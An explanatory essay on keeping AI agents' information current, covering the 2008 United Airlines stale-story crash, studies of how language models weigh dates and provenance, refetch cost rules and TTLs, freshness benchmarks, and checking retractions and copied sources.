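In 2008 an old news story with a new date briefly wiped out about three-quarters of the market value of United Airlines' parent company. The story reported the company's bankruptcy filing and had appeared in the Chicago Tribune on 10 December 2002. It was still on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper also owned by Tribune Co.

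Early on Sunday 7 September 2008, a link to the story appeared in the Sun-Sentinel's list of most viewed business stories. The Wall Street Journal's *Single Web Hit Led to UAL Glitch, Tribune Says* reports Tribune's explanation that a single visit at a quiet hour put it there. Tribune said the link appeared at about 1 a.m. Eastern time, but Google's crawler found no such link at 1:17. The crawler found it at 1:36 and fetched the story.

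Google's Cohen (2008) explains in *Update on United Airlines story* that the story had no dateline, but the top of the page showed that day's date. Google's program treated the story as new and added it to the news index under the date of the crawl, so the index used a retrieval time as a source date.

The story then went unnoticed for about 33 hours, by the count of the Columbia Journalism Review. On Monday morning an employee of an investment newsletter found it through a Google search, as Freed (2008), in *Site posts old story on bankrupt United*, reported, and sent a summary to subscribers of Bloomberg's financial information service. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstruct what happened next:

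| Eastern time, 8 September | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | | $12.30 |
| 10:53 | The summary reaches Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Trading halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

Shares in United's parent fell as much as 76% below the previous close and ended the day 11.2% below it. At the lowest point the company had lost about $1.2 billion in market value. The combined loss for United's parent and four other airlines whose shares also fell was about $3.5 billion. Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, so investors who sold at the bottom could not undo their sales.

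The correction was public more than an hour before trading resumed, but the shares took until the seventh day to return to the level that Carvalho and colleagues' model predicted from the wider market, airline shares and the oil price. The researchers tested several explanations for the delay and found no support for any of them.

A record with the entry "source date unknown, page header shows 7 September 2008" would have given the newsletter a reason to look further. Another clue was the share price in the text, 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12. The readers' comments below the story dated from 2002, Tribune said in a statement quoted by Out-Law News. An agent could check an undated page in a similar way by comparing its figures with current ones.

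### Whether language models favour newer dates

In 2008, people believed a page partly because it looked new, and several recent experiments test whether language models do the same. Fang and colleagues asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 to rank 100 passages by relevance to a query. The researchers then gave the passages invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models rank them again. On average, the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the collection of passages, and one passage moved 95 places. In another test, four of the models chose between two equally relevant passages. When the researchers dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, the models changed their choice in 9% to 25% of cases.

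These figures may overstate the effect of the dates. The oldest dates were at the top of the list, so even a random reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. Fang and colleagues did not report a comparison in which all the passages had the same date, which would have shown how much the rankings changed merely because the text was different.

Newer models can respond very strongly to when events happened. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented cases with conflicting reports and varied the event times independently of the order of the reports in the prompt. Changing the event times shifted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol by 99.8 percentage points and those of Claude Opus 4.7 by 25.3. Report order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol, but it shifted the choices of Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model, by 43.7 points. However, the study varied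 event times, not publication dates, and preferring a later observation is often reasonable.

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) found that small open-weight models followed timestamps more consistently than signs that a source was unreliable. The newer source was always correct in their timestamp test, so the results can't show whether the models would also trust an incorrect source if it had the newer date.

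The experiment closest to the United case is by Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They used 144 questions about changing facts and added misleading documents to the ones that contained the answer, including old documents with new dates. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell as the researchers added more kinds of misleading documents:

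| Documents given to GPT-5.4 mini | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only those that support the answer | 70.8% |
| With outdated documents | 64.6% |
| With outdated and off-topic documents | 55.6% |
| With redated and fabricated documents as well | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The redated documents came with fabricated ones, so the table does not show how much harm the new dates did alone. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues swapped the timestamps of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, and accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping website names lowered it by 23.6 points. The website-name test used a harder set of documents and some invented names chosen to look untrustworthy, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The timestamp result still shows that a false date alone can mislead a model.

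Giving a model an accurate record may not be enough to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models facts about each source, first as prose and then as a structured ledger. The ledger hardly changed how much the models relied on a source's past accuracy. When the researchers added a rule for weighing the evidence, this reliance rose by 39 and 47 points in the two larger models but barely changed in the smallest. In one of the larger models, the rule also reduced the influence of event times by 11.8 points. Developers who supply provenance records should therefore also tell the model how to use them, for example to prefer a later verification time over a later source date, and test whether it does.

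### Keeping the record through summaries and handovers

Agents often shorten what they have read to save space, and a summary can keep a claim but lose its date. It is safest to store the records outside the model's text and number each one. The summary then needs only the number, as in "Adler is transport minister (item 17)", and the software can look up the rest. A sentence that combines several items needs all their numbers. If a number is missing, the software should treat the claim's age as unknown.

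A summary should give the date of a fact, as in "A newspaper named Adler as transport minister on 5 October 2026". Words such as "currently", "today" and "two hours ago" change their meaning when someone reads them later. Times should include a time zone, since an agent in Oslo may pass its notes to one running in California.

Suppose a research agent passes this claim at 16:00 to a second agent that sends invitations. If the second agent's software creates a new record with 16:00 as the retrieval time, the article will look more than four hours newer than it is. The software should instead copy the original record and add the research agent to the chain. PROV has terms for this handover, including communication (one activity uses what another produced) and delegation (one agent acts on behalf of another). A PROV record can also have its own provenance, so the second agent can note who supplied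 the record and when.

The chain also shows whether agents that report the same thing relied on the same source. If three research agents all name Adler and their chains lead to the same article, the coordinating agent has only one piece of evidence. Models can take a shared origin into account when the text makes it clear. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, giving two reports separate origins instead of a shared one shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3.

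### An answer is no fresher than its oldest input

When an agent combines several items, the result needs a verification time of its own. The time of the calculation would be misleading, because doing arithmetic on old figures does not check them. A cautious rule is to use the oldest input that the answer depends on:

verification time of the answer = earliest verification time among its inputs

Suppose a user asks at 15:00 on 6 October what three nights in a hotel will cost in Norwegian kroner. The agent uses three inputs:

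| Input | Value | Last verified | Age at 15:00 | Assumed change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per night | 120 euros | 6 October, 14:55 | 5 minutes | Once a week |
| Exchange rate | 11.50 kroner per euro | 6 October, 09:00 | 6 hours | Four times a day |
| City tax | 5% | 6 July, 15:00 | 92 days | Once in five years |

The total is 3 × 120 × 1.05 × 11.50 = 4,347 kroner. Under the rule, this answer was last verified on 6 July and is 92 days old, even though the agent checked the room price five minutes ago. TTLs work the same way, so the answer expires as soon as any input does.

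The rule prevents an agent from presenting an old figure as new, but it is a poor guide to which input needs checking. If changes happen at random and independently, the chance that all three inputs are still right is

e^(−(λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + λ₃a₃))

where λ is each input's change rate and a its age. The sum in the exponent is about 0.0005 + 1 + 0.05, which gives a chance of 35%. Checking the tax, the oldest input, would raise this only to 37%, whereas checking the exchange rate would raise it to 95%. The likely size of the error matters as well. A small movement in the exchange rate would change the total by a few kroner, but a rise in the tax from 5% to 10% would add 207.

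The rule is too strict for old inputs that cannot have changed. A fact about a finished period, such as who was minister last Monday, doesn't need regular checks, although someone may still correct the record of it. Fixed conversions, such as metres to kilometres, don't need regular checks either.

The rule can also be too strict when the old input makes no difference to the answer. If the user had asked only whether the hotel would cost less than 5,000 kroner, the answer would still be yes unless the tax rose above 20%, assuming the other two inputs were right. The rule also should not count pages the agent opened but did not use. Similarly, in PROV, a painting does not derive from a paint that the painter mixed but never applied.

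Finally, some inputs are alternatives. If an agent reads Brandt's name in last week's copy of the register and again in today's, the answer needs only today's copy, so its verification time is today. The agent can use the newer date only if the newer item supports the answer by itself. A blog post that repeats last week's register does not.

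## Deciding when to look something up again

A record of when each item was last verified lets an agent decide whether the item is recent enough to use. The decision depends on how likely the fact is to have changed, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and what resources a new lookup would use. Tests suggest that language models weigh these factors badly without guidance.

### The rule and the break-even age

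An agent should fetch an item again when

chance that the fact has changed × cost of being wrong > cost of fetching

If a fact changes at random at an average rate λ, the chance that it has changed since it was retrieved is 1 − e^(−λa), where a is the age of the result. Caches use the same formula. For a fact that changes once a day on average, a result two hours old has λa = 2/24, which gives a chance of about 8%. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a fetch, the expected harm from using the old result is about 80 times that of fetching, so the agent should fetch again.

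At the break-even age the two sides are equal. With c for the cost of fetching and L for the loss from an error,

break-even age = −ln(1 − c/L) / λ

In the example, the maximum age is 0.001 days, or about 86 seconds. When the loss from fetching (c) is small compared with the loss from an error (L), the maximum age is close to c/(λL), so an item that changes half as often can be about twice as old before the agent fetches it again.

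| Average rate of change | Fetch costs 1/1000 of an error | Fetch costs 1/100 of an error | Fetch costs 1/10 of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Once a week | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 18 hours |
| Once a month | 43 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| Once a year | 9 hours | 3.7 days | 38 days |

The cost of fetching is the easier one to find. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists typical figures for common tools. A web search costs about half a cent and takes 0.7 to 2 seconds, while a weather query costs about a sixth of a cent and takes 0.2 seconds. At half a cent per search, the first column of the table applies to errors that cost $5. A full estimate would also include the user's waiting time and the price of having the model read the result.

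The cost of an error depends on what the user will do with the answer. Suppose transport ministers in Adler's country serve two years on average, and sending a conference invitation to the wrong person costs $50 in wasted time and embarrassment. At 15:00 on Tuesday the name is 23 hours old, and the chance that it has changed is 0.13%. The expected loss is 6.6 cents, about 13 times the price of a search, so the agent should search again. It should do so whenever the name is more than an hour and three-quarters old. If the user were just curious and a wrong name cost 5 cents, the agent could use a name up to 77 days old.

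### Adjustments to the rule

A fetch is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does. *TRW* (2026), a paper on AI systems that keep an internal picture of a changing world, builds this condition into its refresh rule. If a user wants the cheaper of two flights and the last known fares were 90 and 400 euros, a small change in either fare makes no difference, so the relevant probability is that of a change large enough to make the other flight cheaper. *TRW* also has the agent rule out sources that can't settle the question before it compares the resources needed to consult the rest. Fetching Monday's newspaper article again might take fewer resources than consulting the government's register, but the article could not show whether Adler was still minister.

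The agent may also have the option of leaving a doubtful item out. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, express the value of a check in that situation as

value of checking = min(q × ℓ, (1 − q) × g)

where q is the chance that the item is out of date, ℓ is the loss from using it if it is wrong, and g is the benefit lost by leaving it out if it is right. When ℓ is five times g, a check is most valuable at q = 1/6. Far below that the agent can use the item, and far above it the agent can drop the item, without paying for a check in either case. The formula fits checks that only confirm or refute an old value. If the user needs the current value, a near-certain change is a strong reason to fetch.

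Some facts also change back, which the simple formula ignores. Suppose a mountain road stays open for nine days on average, then closes for one. A report that the road is open is never more than 10% likely to be wrong, however old it is, because the road is open 90% of the time. But a report that it is closed becomes unreliable within a day or two. Wu and colleagues model such facts with two rates, one for leaving the recorded state and one for returning to it.

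Finally, a fetch is more worthwhile if the agent will reuse the result. If ten later questions depend on it, the benefit per question can be a tenth of what would justify a fetch for one question.

### How well models judge when to check

TicToc, the dataset behind *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026), is the most detailed test of whether models make this choice well. Each conversation contains an earlier tool result and ends with a question that the agent could answer from that result or by calling a tool again. For example, an agent books a flight, and the user later asks whether the booking went through.

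The researchers designed 76 scenarios, of which 29 change slowly (such as tax rules), 25 at a medium pace (such as hotel availability) and 22 fast (such as share trading). They wrote example conversations by hand, had GPT-4o generate more, and removed faulty ones, which left 1,864. They made three versions of each, differing only in how much time passes before the last question. These gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours in the fast scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months in the slow ones.

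At least five people rated each of the 5,592 samples, choosing whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 samples on which the raters largely agreed. The raters preferred a tool call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in the other 1,904.

Because direct answers are more common, an agent that never called a tool would agree with the raters on 63% of the samples. The researchers therefore used a normalised alignment rate, which gives both groups equal weight:

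normalised alignment rate = ½ × (share of wanted calls that the agent made + share of unwanted calls that it avoided)

An agent that always calls a tool scores 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, for a rate of 50%, the same as guessing.

The researchers tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3 in several sizes, Mistral's Ministral-8B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Without timestamps, the models had no way of knowing how much time had passed. Most did about as well as guessing, and the best scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, the OpenAI models and some larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but no model scored above 65%.

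Timestamps mostly made the models call tools more often, both when people wanted a call and when they did not. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, as if they were estimating the information's age from the number of messages. Letting the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering hardly helped. Although these models were given timestamps, fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained one.

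The researchers tried four remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on the alignment rate |
|---|---|
| Stating the elapsed time, such as "2 minutes passed" | None for most models, and a gain of 1% to 4% at most for a few |
| A reminder that the environment may change and time has passed | Little or none |
| Worked examples of when to call a tool | A substantial gain for o3 and o4-mini, little for most others |
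| Further training on the raters' preferences | Large gains for all five models trained |

The worked examples included explanations, for instance that soil cannot have dried out five minutes after it was wet, but that the agent should measure it again after four days. The researchers did the further training with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the preferred response in each pair over the rejected one. They trained five open models of up to eight billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26, so the gains were not just memorised answers.

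TicToc measures how well models agree with human raters, who did not know whether the data had changed or how serious an error would be. A model could follow the break-even rule and still disagree with them. But TicToc excludes samples that divided the raters, so the low scores come from cases that people found clear.

### Results on newer models

There seem to be no published TicToc results for the leading models of late 2026, but newer models show similar weaknesses in related tests. For *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 940 responses from five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. In a typical case, a user books a health check for 6 May, returns to the conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The agent still has its notes about fasting before the appointment, and it can call a clock.

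The models reliably called the clock tool and often noted in their reasoning that the appointment's date had passed, but many still told the user to prepare for it. Giving them the current date reduced this error, and telling them that the appointment's date had passed eliminated it. Models that recognised the date had passed often made a different mistake by assuming, without evidence in the notes, that the user had attended.

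This worked, although stating the elapsed time in TicToc did almost nothing. The difference is probably that "the date has passed" already contains the conclusion, whereas "three hours have passed" leaves the model to judge whether three hours is long for that kind of fact. If a model is meant to act on age, the software should therefore probably give the limit along with the age, as in "three hours old, limit one hour". The two studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

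*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tool results that expire, such as temporary download links. An agent had to use each result before it expired and copy it without errors. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 77.8%, and newer or larger models were not consistently better. The score combines timing with accurate copying, so it does not show how many failures came from expiry alone.

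In October 2026, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues tested in *TRAP* whether showing an agent how fresh its earlier tool results are stops it from misusing those that no longer apply to its task. When the results were very old, showing GPT-5.5 fields such as age and version reduced errors from ten in ten trials to six in ten. When the results were recent or moderately old, GPT-5.5 made errors in all ten trials, with or without the fields. The tool results were also unsuitable for reasons other than age, which helps explain why the fields didn't help with recent ones. When the surrounding software checked whether each result was still valid for the task, the errors disappeared and no legitimate actions were blocked.

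### Leaving the choice to the model or to software

A developer can let the model decide when to look something up again or have software enforce a time limit. To enforce a limit, the developer sets a time to live (TTL) for each type of fact, and the software applies it regardless of the model's judgment. A TTL applies the break-even rule in advance, using typical costs and the average change rate for that type.

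In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) show how much such limits can achieve. They simulated a company whose software licences, staff, prices and contracts change over time, and asked an agent 180 questions about it. The software refreshed licence assignments and user status every day, prices every 7 days and contract terms every 30. They counted an answer as outdated if it was wrong when given but had been right when the software last fetched the data.

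| Data behind the outdated answers, 28 days after the first copy | With scheduled refresh | Without refresh |
|---|---|---|
| User status (1-day TTL) | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments (1-day TTL) | 0 | 10 |
| Prices (7-day TTL) | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms (30-day TTL) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 45 |

One day after the first copy, both versions gave the same seven outdated answers, because it was too early for the schedule to make a difference. After 28 days, the copies of contract terms were the oldest but caused no errors, because contracts rarely changed. The TTL multiplied by the change rate predicts where errors will appear much better than either does alone. The study used one model and invented data. It compared scheduled refreshing only with no refreshing, so it did not test whether a model choosing when to refresh would have done as well.

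Software can also apply the full rule instead of fixed limits. Wu and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 26 notes about a simulated world in which paths closed and prices changed without notice. Without rechecking, the model succeeded in 85.8% of steps that relied on a note that was still true and 6.3% of steps that relied on an outdated one. The researchers then allowed 12 rechecks per hundred steps and compared ways of using them. Rechecking only when the expected benefit justified the effort gave a success rate of 71.9%, compared with 61.9% for rechecking eagerly without weighing the effort and 61.4% for rechecking on a fixed schedule.

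With no limit on rechecks, the cost-based scheduler spent 11.0% of all steps on them and the eager scheduler spent 70.7%. Even without a limit, the eager agent did worse than the cost-based agent did with one, partly because each recheck used a step that could have gone towards a task. The cost-based scheduler added little overhead because it used only arithmetic and never called the model.

These results suggest using software for the parts of the decision that can be calculated. Software has a clock, subtracts dates correctly and gives the same answer each time, and a developer can inspect its rules. A model can take account of things that no developer listed in advance. It can detect that a user is about to sign a contract and needs certainty, or read that the prime minister will announce a reshuffle this afternoon and treat this morning's list of ministers as doubtful. It can also handle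 unfamiliar types of fact. Even in the simulated company, the list of measures that Singh and colleagues prepared covered only 9 of the 22 that their questions required, and an agent on the open web will meet far more gaps.

Zhai and colleagues have a model label each tool request, but they use fixed rules to decide whether to reuse an earlier result because the model's judgement might vary from one request to the next. The default time-to-live (TTL), which is how long a result can be reused, is zero for commands such as sending a message, 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 seconds for computed results and an hour for static knowledge. In a test on 50 requests, the model's TTL labels matched human ones 92% of the time.

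A sensible extension would let the model request a check before the TTL ends but never postpone one. A mistaken request would then cause only an extra fetch, and a model that overlooks the passage of time could not keep using an expired item. The software could apply a short default TTL to types missing from the list. No published study seems to compare this arrangement with letting the same model decide when to check, so the case for it rests on the separate findings about what models do badly and what software does well.

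### Estimating how often a fact changes

Every version of the rule needs a change rate. If a source keeps a full history, the developer can calculate the rate by dividing the number of changes by the length of the period. A price that changed six times in 90 days changed once every 15 days on average.

Usually the agent has only its own checks. Suppose it checks a page daily for 30 days and finds it changed on 12 of them. Dividing 12 by 30 gives 0.4 changes a day, which is too low, because a daily check counts several changes as one. Under the constant-rate model, the share of checks that find no change should be about e^(−λI), where I is the interval between checks, so

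λ ≈ −ln(1 − changed checks / all checks) / I

This gives −ln(0.6), or about 0.51 changes a day. If every check finds a change, the formula has no finite answer and the agent needs to check more often.

If no check has found a change, the estimated rate of change is zero, which wrongly implies that the agent never needs to look again. After 90 days without a change, a cautious developer could assume a rate of once every 30 days until more evidence arrives, because a source that changed that often would go 90 days without changing only about 5% of the time (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05).

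A new item has no history, so the agent has to estimate its rate of change from similar items. Singh and colleagues recommend measuring these rates before choosing TTLs, because people's sense of which data are important poorly predicts which data change. The rate also has to match the question. In their runs with scheduled refresh, 14 of the 15 outdated answers came from prices, and all 14 concerned total spending or which department spent most. A total changes whenever any price in it does, so if each of 50 prices changes once a year, their sum changes about once a week.

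The rates at which facts change can also shift, so the agent should keep updating its estimates of them. Ordinary work supplies some of the evidence. An agent that follows a noted route and finds the path open has confirmed the note without a separate check, and Wu and colleagues' scheduler collects all such observations before it makes any separate checks. They also tested a timetable based on published estimates of how quickly different facts go out of date. Its success rate fell from 68.3% to 46.7% as the simulated world departed from those estimates, while their own scheduler stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. In a separate test, replacing the scheduler's calibrated probabilities with uncalibrated ones lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, more than removing any other part did.

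## Checking a claim against its authoritative source

Once an agent decides to look something up again, it has to find the record that settles the fact and compare the claim with it.

### The steps of a check

Suppose that at 15:00 on Tuesday an agent has the newspaper article that names Adler as transport minister and needs to check whether Adler still holds the post.

1. Identify who can settle the fact. The government appoints ministers, so the authoritative source is its register.
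2. Trace the claim back to its origin. Normally the agent follows links and citations. This article gives no source for the name, so the agent searches for the government's list of ministers, leaving Adler's name out of the query.
3. Fetch the current record, or revalidate a stored copy. The agent requests a live copy if its tool allows that.
4. Compare the claim with the record. The register lists Brandt from noon on 6 October, so the claim is out of date.
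5. Record the result. The software stores Brandt's name with a verification time of 15:00. It keeps the entry for Adler and adds noon as the end of its effective period.

Two statements can differ without either being outdated. For example, one price may include tax while the other doesn't, or the newest version of a program may differ between Windows and Linux. Hu and colleagues collected test documents of this kind by searching for real pages that matched a question except for one condition. Under their instructions, a page's date could come from its visible metadata or a news URL, but not from a copyright footer, an event in the text or a search engine's crawl. An old date in the URL did not prove that a page was outdated, since the publisher might have updated it.

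### Who settles which fact

| Fact | Who settles it | What an agent often finds instead |
|---|---|---|
| What a law says today | The official gazette or the legislature's official text | A law firm's summary, or a text without the latest amendment |
| What an item costs | The seller's quote for that buyer and date | A review or a price-comparison page |
| The latest version of a program | The maintainers' release page, or the registry where they publish | A tutorial or forum answer |
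| Whether a journal has retracted a paper | The journal | A review, or a PDF saved years ago |

The most convenient version of a law is often unofficial. The European Union publishes consolidated texts that merge a law with its later amendments, but only the versions in its Official Journal have legal force. A law may also appear in a gazette months before it takes effect, so the agent has to compare dates as well as wording.

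For software, "latest" may mean the newest release, the newest stable release, or the newest release compatible with the user's other programs. Registries can also record something like a retraction. On PyPI, the main Python package registry, maintainers can mark a faulty release as "yanked", and installers then skip it unless someone requests that exact version.

A journal can settle whether it has retracted a paper, but nobody has the authority to settle whether the paper's finding is true, how large a crowd was, or what caused a war. For claims like these, the agent should look for the original observations, record who made each one and when, and report any disagreement. It should measure the claim's age from the most recent original observation, not from the day it found other pages repeating the claim.

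### Looking up a retraction

Suppose a user asks about a drug for nausea after surgery, and the agent traces a health website's claim back through a guideline and a systematic review to one trial. The agent now needs to check whether the trial is still considered valid. The trial has a DOI, a permanent identifier, which its publisher registered with Crossref, a non-profit that keeps records of scholarly publications.

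Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 and made it public. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, publishers never reported many of the retractions it lists to Crossref. Retraction Watch finds them by searching publishers' websites and scholarly databases, among other methods, and updates the data every working day. An entry gives the dates of the paper and the retraction, the DOIs of both if they exist, and the reasons. The database also lists reinstatements, so an agent can see when a journal has reversed a retraction.

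A developer can download the whole Retraction Watch database as a file or have the agent query Crossref for one DOI. If a journal has retracted the paper, the paper's record should contain an `updated-by` field that identifies the retraction notice. The notice's record has an `update-to` field that points back to the paper. The `source` field shows whether the report came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. Crossref warns that the same retraction may appear more than once. An entry from each source is weak confirmation, because Retraction Watch may have taken its entry from the publisher's website.

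The agent should do this lookup with a database query instead of asking a model, because none of the nine AI tools that Labenbacher and colleagues tested handled retracted papers consistently.

Crossref also runs Crossmark, a button that publishers place on web pages and in PDFs. Clicking it shows the paper's current status, so a reader can learn of a retraction even from a PDF downloaded years earlier. Crossref's *What content can be registered with the Crossmark service?* explains that the button means only that the publisher is maintaining the document somewhere, so the copy carrying it may be out of date. Publishers should not put the button on preprints or authors' manuscripts. If a journal moves to a publisher that doesn't take part, the button may show the status as unknown. After consulting its members in 2024, Crossref reported that few of them used Crossmark and that it could be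 unclear who was responsible for updating the records.

In *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body, recommends how publishers should flag retracted papers. They should put "RETRACTED:" before the title, with the colon to distinguish a retracted paper from one with a title like "Retracted Teeth". They should also watermark the PDF, link the paper and the notice to each other, make the notice free to read, and send machine-readable notices to the databases that received the paper. These practices would help agents too, but they are voluntary, and NISO warns that people and machines may wrongly take a missing tag to mean there are no concerns.

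### How far the registries disagree

*Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023), by Jodi Schneider and colleagues, combined the lists of retracted items from Crossref, Retraction Watch and two large citation databases, Scopus and Web of Science. Only 1,593 of the 49,924 DOIs on the combined list (3%) appeared as retracted in all four sources.

Most of the gap comes from coverage, because a database can't mark a paper it doesn't include. A fairer measure counts only items that one source marked as retracted and another included without the mark. There were 10,512 of these (21%). Scopus lacked the mark for 32% of the listed items it covered, Crossref for 7% and Web of Science for 4%.

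Some of the marks were also wrong or misplaced. Of the 201 items the researchers checked by hand, 115 were retracted publications and 59 were retraction notices. An agent that looks up the DOI of a notice could therefore report the notice itself as retracted. The figures date from before Crossref added Retraction Watch's data to its own, so those two sources should now agree more often. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, a wider comparison by Schneider's group, covered 11 databases and 85,392 items and again found low agreement.

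A retraction mark can also disappear from a database. *Dataset tracking DOIs marked as retracted in Crossref as of April 2023* (Salami, 2025) lists 208 items that Crossref no longer marked as retracted in July 2024. The researchers could not tell from Crossref alone whether it had corrected a mistake or lost a valid mark, so they checked each item on its publisher's website.

An agent can do the same. If any registry reports a retraction, it should open the journal's page and read the notice. If none does, it should record "no notice found", along with the names of the registries it checked and the time of the check.

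### What a lookup by DOI misses

A DOI lookup is quick and works well if the paper has a DOI and the registry has recorded its retraction. Some entries in the Retraction Watch data have no DOI, so the agent would have to search for them by title and author. A preprint may have a different DOI from the published article, and a search for one DOI may miss a notice attached to the other. The data covers expressions of concern and corrections less completely than retractions.

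Looking up a systematic review shows only whether a journal has retracted the review itself. Journals have retracted most of the trials in the 2006 comparison of two anti-nausea drugs, but the agent would learn this only by looking up each trial. It can skip papers the review cites only as background, but a guideline that draws on 30 reviews of 15 trials each would still require 450 lookups. A downloaded copy of the database makes this practical, as long as the developer replaces the copy every working day.

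NISO recommends that publishers notify those responsible for any work, such as a meta-analysis, that relies heavily on a retracted paper. The recommendation applies only "where appropriate and feasible", and the people notified decide what to do. An agent therefore can't assume that someone has already corrected the meta-analysis.

One retracted trial does not make the whole review wrong, as Xu and colleagues' recalculations showed. If the agent has the figures for each trial, it can repeat the review's calculation without the retracted trial. Otherwise, it can say that the review includes a retracted trial and look for a newer review that leaves it out.

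No lookup will find papers that use a retracted result without citing it.

### Many pages, one outdated claim

When an agent can't reach the authority, it may be tempted to accept whatever most pages say. That works only if the pages are independent. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, developed a method for detecting copying from the history of each source's updates. They illustrate it with five invented sources that list where database researchers work. One of the researchers, Halevy, moved from the University of Washington to Google in 2005. At the end of 2007 the sources list:

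| Source | Halevy's employer | Year of last update | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Google | 2007 | Own observation |
| S2 | Google | 2005 | Own observation |
| S3 | University of Washington | 2006 | Copied from S1 |
| S4 | University of Washington | 2005 | Copied from S1 |
| S5 | University of Washington | 2007 | Copied from S3 |

A majority vote gives the wrong employer by three to two. All three wrong entries come from S1, which has since corrected its own entry. Choosing the newest update doesn't help either, because S5 copied the old employer in the same year that S1 changed to Google.

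An agent sees only the listed employers and dates and has to infer the copying. The most revealing clue is a shared mistake. Let E be the share of occasions on which a source avoids errors, m the number of possible wrong values, and s the chance that a copier copies a given update. The chance that a source will publish one particular wrong value is

(1 − E) / m if it works independently

about s if it is copying from a source that has just published that value

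With E = 0.95, m = 100 and s = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.8, so the shared mistake is 1,600 times as likely if the source is copying. A shared correct value is much weaker evidence of copying. If an independent source would have published it promptly 43% of the time, a copier would have done so about 89% of the time, or about twice as often.

Copying is also likely to be suspected when two sources that each cover a small part of the field publish mostly the same updates at about the same time. A source may also be copying if it publishes a value after it has stopped being true, as S3 and S5 did with Halevy's old job. A slow source can publish updates later than others without copying them, so the method estimates each source's usual speed, coverage and accuracy before it treats lateness as evidence of copying.

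The calculation uses a hidden Markov model, which infers a changing state that can't be observed directly by using the evidence it leaves. Each pair of sources is in one of three states: the two are independent, one is currently copying from the other, or one is a copier but is currently working by itself. The model assumes that a source that copied recently will probably remain a copier. In the example, it gives a probability of almost 1 that S5 was copying from S3 in 2003 and 2007, which is correct, and 0.02 for 2005.

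The method then gives less weight to updates that are probably copies when it decides which value is true. This is circular, since recognising a mistake requires knowing the truth. The method therefore starts with a rough guess and alternates between estimating the copying and the true values until the values stop changing. Its first pass dated Halevy's move to 2003, and later passes corrected this to 2005.

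Dong and colleagues also tried the method on 12 websites that listed restaurants in Manhattan, which they downloaded weekly for two months in early 2009. They found 467 restaurants that at least one website had dropped, phoned each one, and learned that 280 had closed. Google Maps still listed 228 of the closed restaurants.

| Rule for deciding that a restaurant had closed | Share of its "closed" verdicts that were right | Share of closed restaurants found |
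|---|---|---|
| At least two websites had dropped it | 94% | 34% |
| Weighing each website's quality | 83% | 88% |
| Weighing quality and copying | 86% | 87% |

Most of the improvement came from judging the quality of the sources, and accounting for copying added little. The method found copying between 12 of the 66 pairs of websites, but the researchers could not confirm this directly. In simulations where all the sources were very good, it sometimes wrongly labeled an independent source as a copier.

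An agent that reads each page only once can't use the full method, which needs a history of updates. When Dong and colleagues applied a simpler detector to only the latest values in simulated data, it scored 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agent can still look for the same clues, such as a shared misspelling, a shared outdated figure or identical wording. It should count pages that share such a mistake as one source until it finds separate origins for them.

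### When older and newer sources conflict

Even when an agent retrieves the current version of a document, the model may use an old version retrieved with it. Hu and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they added outdated documents to correct ones. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes outdated documents overriding answers the model would otherwise have got right, so a search can leave the user worse off than no search. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) reports that when models answer from Wikipedia text, the collection date assigned to the text can change the answer. Developers therefore have to make sure the date they attach to a document is right.

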